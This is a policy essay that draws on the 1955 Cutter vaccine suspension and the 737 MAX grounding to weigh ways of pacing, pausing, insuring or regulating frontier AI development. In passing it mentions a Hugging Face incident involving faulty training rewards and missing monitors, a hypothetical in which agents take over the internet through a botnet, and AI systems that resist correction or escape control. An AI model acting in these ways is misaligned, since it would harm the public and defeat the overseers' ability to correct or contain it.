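On 12 April 1955, the day researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had succeeded in a large trial, the US government licensed six companies to make it. Manufacturers treated the poliovirus in the vaccine with formaldehyde to make it harmless. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) gives a day-by-day account of what went wrong.

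On 25 April, officials heard about a child in Chicago who had become paralysed about a week after an injection of vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company. Reports of five more cases arrived from California the next day. The paralysis tended to begin in the injected limb, which pointed to the vaccine as the cause. On 27 April the Surgeon General asked Cutter to recall all its vaccine, and within an hour the company had told its distributors to do so.

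At first the government withdrew only Cutter's product. Eleven experts met on 29 and 30 April and agreed that vaccination with the other companies' products should continue, though officials stopped approving new batches. A smaller group then asked all six companies for their complete production records. Until then, the companies had sent records only for batches they wanted to sell, so officials had never seen the records of failed batches. The managers who launched Challenger later made a similar mistake by looking only at the flights with damaged rings.

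The complete records showed that live virus often survived the formaldehyde longer than Salk's method predicted. Every manufacturer relied on that method, so the problem might not be limited to Cutter. On 7 May the Surgeon General recommended suspending polio vaccination nationwide.

Scientists then inspected the factories one by one. The government cleared Parke Davis's vaccine again on 13 May and Eli Lilly's two days later, and it released some vaccine from two other companies on 1 June. New rules required more tests at two critical points in production, including one on samples from the finished containers. The rules also standardised manufacturers' sampling and were to become binding; the old ones had only been guidelines. By July the government had stationed a scientist at each company's plant.

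Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted 204 cases associated with Cutter's vaccine, including 158 with paralysis and 11 deaths. Later accounts, such as the article *The Cutter Incident*, often give 10 deaths. Only 79 of the patients had received the vaccine. The other 125 were relatives or other people in the community, so most of the victims had never agreed to the injection.

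Haste contributed to the Cutter accident. In the 1954 trial, the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government had each tested the vaccine before any child received it. In 1955 the government approved most batches from the paperwork and had finished its own tests for live virus on only about half of them. The Public Health Service acknowledged that the vaccine had gone from experiment to mass production with "unprecedented rapidity". Treanor (2006), in *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's history of the case, adds that the manufacturers did not fully understand the process for inactivating the virus.

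In hindsight, the rates of paralysis suggest that recalling Cutter's vaccine would have been enough, without a national suspension. About 14 in every 100,000 people who received Cutter's vaccine developed paralytic polio within a month, compared with 0.4 in 100,000 for the other four companies whose vaccine was in use. But officials also suspected one batch from another company, Wyeth, after several cases in Maryland. Laboratories never found live virus in that batch, but officials could not have known in early May how many others would come under suspicion.

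The suspension could also have done harm if it had lasted. Preliminary figures from upstate New York, which Langmuir and colleagues report, cover children aged six to ten between May and October 1955. Paralytic polio struck 20.9 in 100,000 unvaccinated children but only 4.0 in 100,000 vaccinated ones. At those rates, leaving a million children unvaccinated for the season would have caused this many more paralytic cases:

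1,000,000 × (20.9 − 4.0)/100,000 = 169

That is slightly more than the 158 paralytic cases associated with Cutter. The estimate is rough, since the children were not randomly assigned to the two groups and polio rates varied widely from place to place. Still, it shows why the government was right to investigate quickly and to restart one manufacturer at a time.

On 31 May, President Eisenhower defended the delay, saying that "from that delay science has gained new knowledge, new safeguards" (*Statement by the President on the Polio Vaccine Situation*, 1955). He had an obvious reason to reassure parents, but later evidence supports him. By November, Langmuir and colleagues had found no evidence against any batch released under the new standards.

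### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators responded too narrowly to the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA (2020) explains that the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall, these engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allowed. Boeing corrected this with software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high.

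On the Lion Air flight, the sensor gave false readings. Whenever the pilots used a switch to bring the nose back up, the software reset itself and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each push moved part of the tail by a fixed amount, regardless of how far it had already moved. After several pushes, the pilots could no longer counteract them by pulling on the control column.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure. It also told Boeing to change the software, but the planes kept flying in the meantime. The revised procedure changed one practice, and it depended on pilots diagnosing the fault correctly while several other warnings distracted them. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

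China grounded its MAXs the next day, and European regulators soon followed. The FAA waited until 13 March, when satellite data and wreckage suggested that the two crashes had the same cause. Waiting for such evidence was reasonable before blaming the software, but less so before grounding the planes. Two crashes of a new model within five months were already alarming, and a few days of cancelled flights would have done far less harm than a third crash.

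The grounding lasted 616 days, until 18 November 2020. The FAA required changes on seven safety issues. The software now compares two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never so far that the pilots cannot recover. Boeing also had to make a warning that the sensors disagree work on every MAX, because it had worked only for airlines that chose an optional display.

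Before an American airline could fly a MAX again, it had to install the changes and test both sensors, and its pilots had to complete special training. Other countries decided for themselves when to let the planes return.

The review also found dangers that had not caused either crash, including wiring that was too close together and a very unlikely computer fault that would have required a quick response from the crew. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 had a similar benefit, when its agents found previously unknown flaws in the company's defences.

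Passengers could fly on other aircraft while the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded, so the halt probably caused few deaths, if any. Grounding every airliner for 20 months would have been much harder to defend, because many people would have driven instead, and driving is far more dangerous.

### Which response fits an AI accident?

Some AI accidents need only a repair. When a mistaken internet connection was behind Anthropic's incidents, the obvious remedy was to disconnect that test environment and check the others. A fault in one model is a reason to withdraw it. OpenAI did something like this when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its test results, before the public had used it.

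Restricting a technology only in certain sectors suits errors whose harm depends on where the technology is used. A model that occasionally produces false information is a nuisance to someone planning a holiday but could kill a patient if a hospital relied on it to set drug doses. Hospitals could require a pharmacist to approve each dose until the error rate was low enough, while everyone else kept using the model without this check.

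The Hugging Face incident calls for more than one response. The missing monitors needed a repair. The faulty training rewards were a deeper problem and a reason to hold back the next generation, because a more capable model trained the same way could do much more damage. Anthropic and Meta had similar, milder incidents, which makes a shared fault more likely, as the six vaccine companies' records did in 1955. The AI evidence is weaker, though, because the vaccine companies all followed the same method, while AI companies keep much of their training secret.

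Halting the whole field would require stronger evidence, such as systems from several developers resisting correction despite different safeguards. But by then a halt might come too late. People who expect an irreversible accident therefore want governments to act on tests and forecasts before one occurs.

### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei's plan mainly concerns the next generation of AI. In June 2026, he announced a legislative proposal on testing the most advanced models. By September, he thought testing was not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI: the speed at which AI is helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident.

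He accepts that the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. His concern is that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks this might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
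2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Under the pacing Amodei describes, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

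That is a sensible condition for releasing or extending a model, but its value depends on what the evaluators can do if they disagree with the company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent an authority that can order a bank to change course. Evaluators who are there at a company's invitation can only report what they find.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time for safety research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) suggests five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement,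 and pacing.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes careful developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Whether Anthropic slows down or stops depends on that belief, so outsiders need to know what evidence would change it.

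Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is dangerous but doesn't trust the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that slows everyone equally would preserve the leader's position, so Anthropic has a commercial motive to support one, as Edison had for his voltage limit in 1889. But unlike Edison's limit, Amodei's plan would restrict his own company too, if an independent body set the pace.

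### Thresholds in company policies

Some AI companies have also promised to add safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of ability, without waiting for an accident. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The "Critical" requirement is why work on Astra slowed in August 2026.

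Anthropic has thresholds for AI that automates research. According to the AI podcast producer SmarterX, one applies when the rate of progress doubles. Another concerns models that could fully replace Anthropic's research staff, with a factor of five in cost as the cut-off. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was too uncertain to show whether the rate of progress had doubled. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

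An advantage of thresholds is that they let a company act on a forecast, whereas an accident report always arrives after the harm. But a threshold slows a company only if crossing it requires the company to do something that takes time. The company also measures whether it has crossed the threshold, and it can rewrite the policy. Boeing, by contrast, could neither change the FAA's conditions for the MAX nor decide that it had met them.

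### Proposals for a wider pause

Some well-known calls to slow the whole AI industry ask for a way to do so later. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that people should have a way to slow or pause the most advanced AI work (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared AI development to a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

The employees' letter of July, "Pacing the Frontier", made a similar request and had more than 1,200 signatures by the time Fortune (2026) covered it. The signatories wanted countries to develop the necessary "technical and governance tools" together (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). This would be worth doing even if nobody ever used the tools, because it would keep an important choice open.

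The AI Futures Project itself wants to go further, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. The organisation defines pacing as controlling when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AI above a stated level of ability. Its main plan puts international agreement first, but the organisation suggests that starting with American regulation may be good in practice.

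It is easy to check whether a pause has reached an end date such as 2040, but reaching that date would not make a system safe. Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", in a passage quoted by the legal publication Lawfare. The 1955 suspension met all three requirements within about three weeks because officials had a known virus to test for. AI developers have no equally reliable test for whether a system would try to escape human control, so they would find it much harder to say what should end a pause.

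### Would rivals carry on?

The most common objection is that a developer who slows down will lose to one who doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Here, each company gains by racing, even if all of them would prefer a slower race.

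The companies can't easily solve this by themselves. Lawfare explains that American antitrust law forbids some agreements between competitors regardless of their purpose. These can include agreements to limit output, so a detailed pact about when to release models might be illegal. A government could remove this obstacle by imposing the limits itself or passing an exemption, which is why Amodei says some kinds of coordination need government support.

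Other countries are harder to bind to a slowdown. Suppose the nearest foreign rival is eight months behind. If the leading country stops, the rival catches up in eight months. If the leader halves its pace instead, the rival needs 16 months to catch up, but the leader makes eight months of progress in that time. Either way, safety researchers gain eight months, which is less than the year or two Amodei wants.

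The answer changes if the rival depends on the leader, for example by copying its methods or training on its models' output. If halving the leader's pace slows the rival by a quarter, the rival takes 32 months to catch up and safety researchers gain 16 months. The commentary *America First* asks whether the United States could pace AI alone, arguing that no other country can produce a frontier model. If that is true, the fear of being overtaken is a weaker reason to keep racing than it seems.

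Anthropic writes that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power, thanks partly to American export controls. A larger lead gives them more room to slow down, but it also gives China a reason to suspect that an agreement is meant to keep it behind, and Amodei wants to maintain the controls while negotiating. The White House has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is a modest start that could show whether the two governments tell each other about accidents, though doing so is much easier than letting each other inspect data centres.

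### Would a pause store up a larger jump?

Companies might keep buying chips during a pause and use them all when it ended. If their computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, they would have four times as much after a one-year pause and 64 times as much after three years. The first model after the pause could then be a much bigger step than any developers had tested before. Small steps make it easier to learn from experience, so such a pause could make the next accident worse.

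This is a stronger argument against a sudden restart than against a pause. If regulators allowed each new model to use at most twice the computing power of the last one they had tested, developers would need two steps to use a fourfold increase. Developers could spend the extra computing power on safety research in the meantime. Amodei's version partly avoids the problem because models would keep improving, but more slowly.

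The size of the jump also depends on whether companies keep buying chips. A company that cannot sell better models may have less money and less reason to buy chips, so a long pause would probably store up less computing power than these figures suggest. The pauses of 2026 lasted only days or weeks, which is too short to test this. A better estimate would require knowing how much chip orders fell after a longer delay, and how much of AI's progress comes from computing power rather than from experiments that a pause would also stop.

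### Would temporary rules become permanent?

History gives this objection some support. California's 1976 ban on new nuclear plants was meant to last only until the waste problem was solved, but it was still in force more than 40 years later. Japan's reactors also stayed off for much longer than an inspection required.

Other halts ended fairly quickly. Vaccination resumed with the first manufacturer's product six days after the national suspension, and scientists relaxed the early limits on DNA experiments as evidence accumulated. In both cases, the people affected by the halt could do something to end it. A vaccine company could change its process and pass a test, whereas no California utility could solve the national waste problem on its own. An AI rule is more likely to become permanent if it requires proof that AI in general is safe than if it requires a particular model to pass specific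 tests.

Legislators can also set an expiry date, after which a pause ends unless they vote to renew it. This protects against pauses that continue through neglect. But the pause may lapse while the danger remains, particularly if companies lobby against renewal. An expiry date therefore suits a pause that follows a limited accident better than one meant to prevent an irreversible accident.

### Would delay cost lives?

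This objection is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, delaying those cures by even a few months would lead to many more deaths.

How many deaths an AI slowdown would cause depends on what people delay. If developers held back only the next generation of models, researchers could keep using existing ones to look for drugs, and patients would lose only the extra benefit of the newer model. Clinical trials would take time with either model. Researchers could measure the loss by comparing how quickly drug candidates advance with successive models and which stages hold them up. If trials account for most of the delay, slowing AI development would cause fewer deaths than Andreessen fears.

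Both sides could use the polio figures, because officials counted the people the vaccine had harmed and later compared vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, and economists' estimates of the value of waiting rest mostly on assumptions. Until better figures exist, a regulator can at least exempt work with clear medical benefits and little risk from a slowdown.

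### Liability and insurance

Governments could also make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them choose their own pace. An insurer would then charge more for a riskier model. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident. The expected loss is

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

If six more months of safety work reduced the chance to 0.2%, the expected loss would fall to $20 million. The developer should wait if the delay would cost less than the $80 million it saves. No regulator has to choose a date, and a company that finds a faster way to make its model safe can release it sooner.

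The trouble is that six months may be worth far more than $80 million to a leading AI company. If the delay would cost it $5 billion in profit, the same safety work would be worthwhile only if the possible damages were at least

$5 billion ÷ 0.008 = $625 billion

That is several times what insurers worldwide pay for natural disasters in a typical year. Liability therefore works better for encouraging cheap precautions, such as extending monitors a company already uses elsewhere, than for getting the company to delay its main product.

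Insurers also need data on past losses to set prices. Fire insurers could write useful rules for wiring in the 1880s because fires were common and a burned building had a known value. Nuclear accidents were too rare and potentially too expensive for insurers to cover fully, so in 1957 Congress limited how much nuclear companies could owe after an accident. The limit kept the industry going but weakened the companies' financial incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

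Liability can also slow a technology too much, and the Cutter case is a famous example. A jury found that the company had not been negligent, but the courts still held it liable. This was fair to the victims, who would otherwise have gone uncompensated for injuries from a vaccine that benefited the public. But Offit argues that later lawsuits based on this precedent drove companies out of making vaccines. In 1986 Congress created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove negligence.

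A similar fund could compensate victims of AI accidents even when they could not show which mistake caused the harm. A flat tax would give developers little reason to be careful, so safer developers should pay less. Governments could also require insurance before a developer trained or released a very capable model. If no insurer would cover the model, the developer would have to wait, much as if the model had failed a safety test. But insurers would consider only the losses they might have to pay, so they would have no financial reason to worry about an accident that killed everyone who could make a claim.
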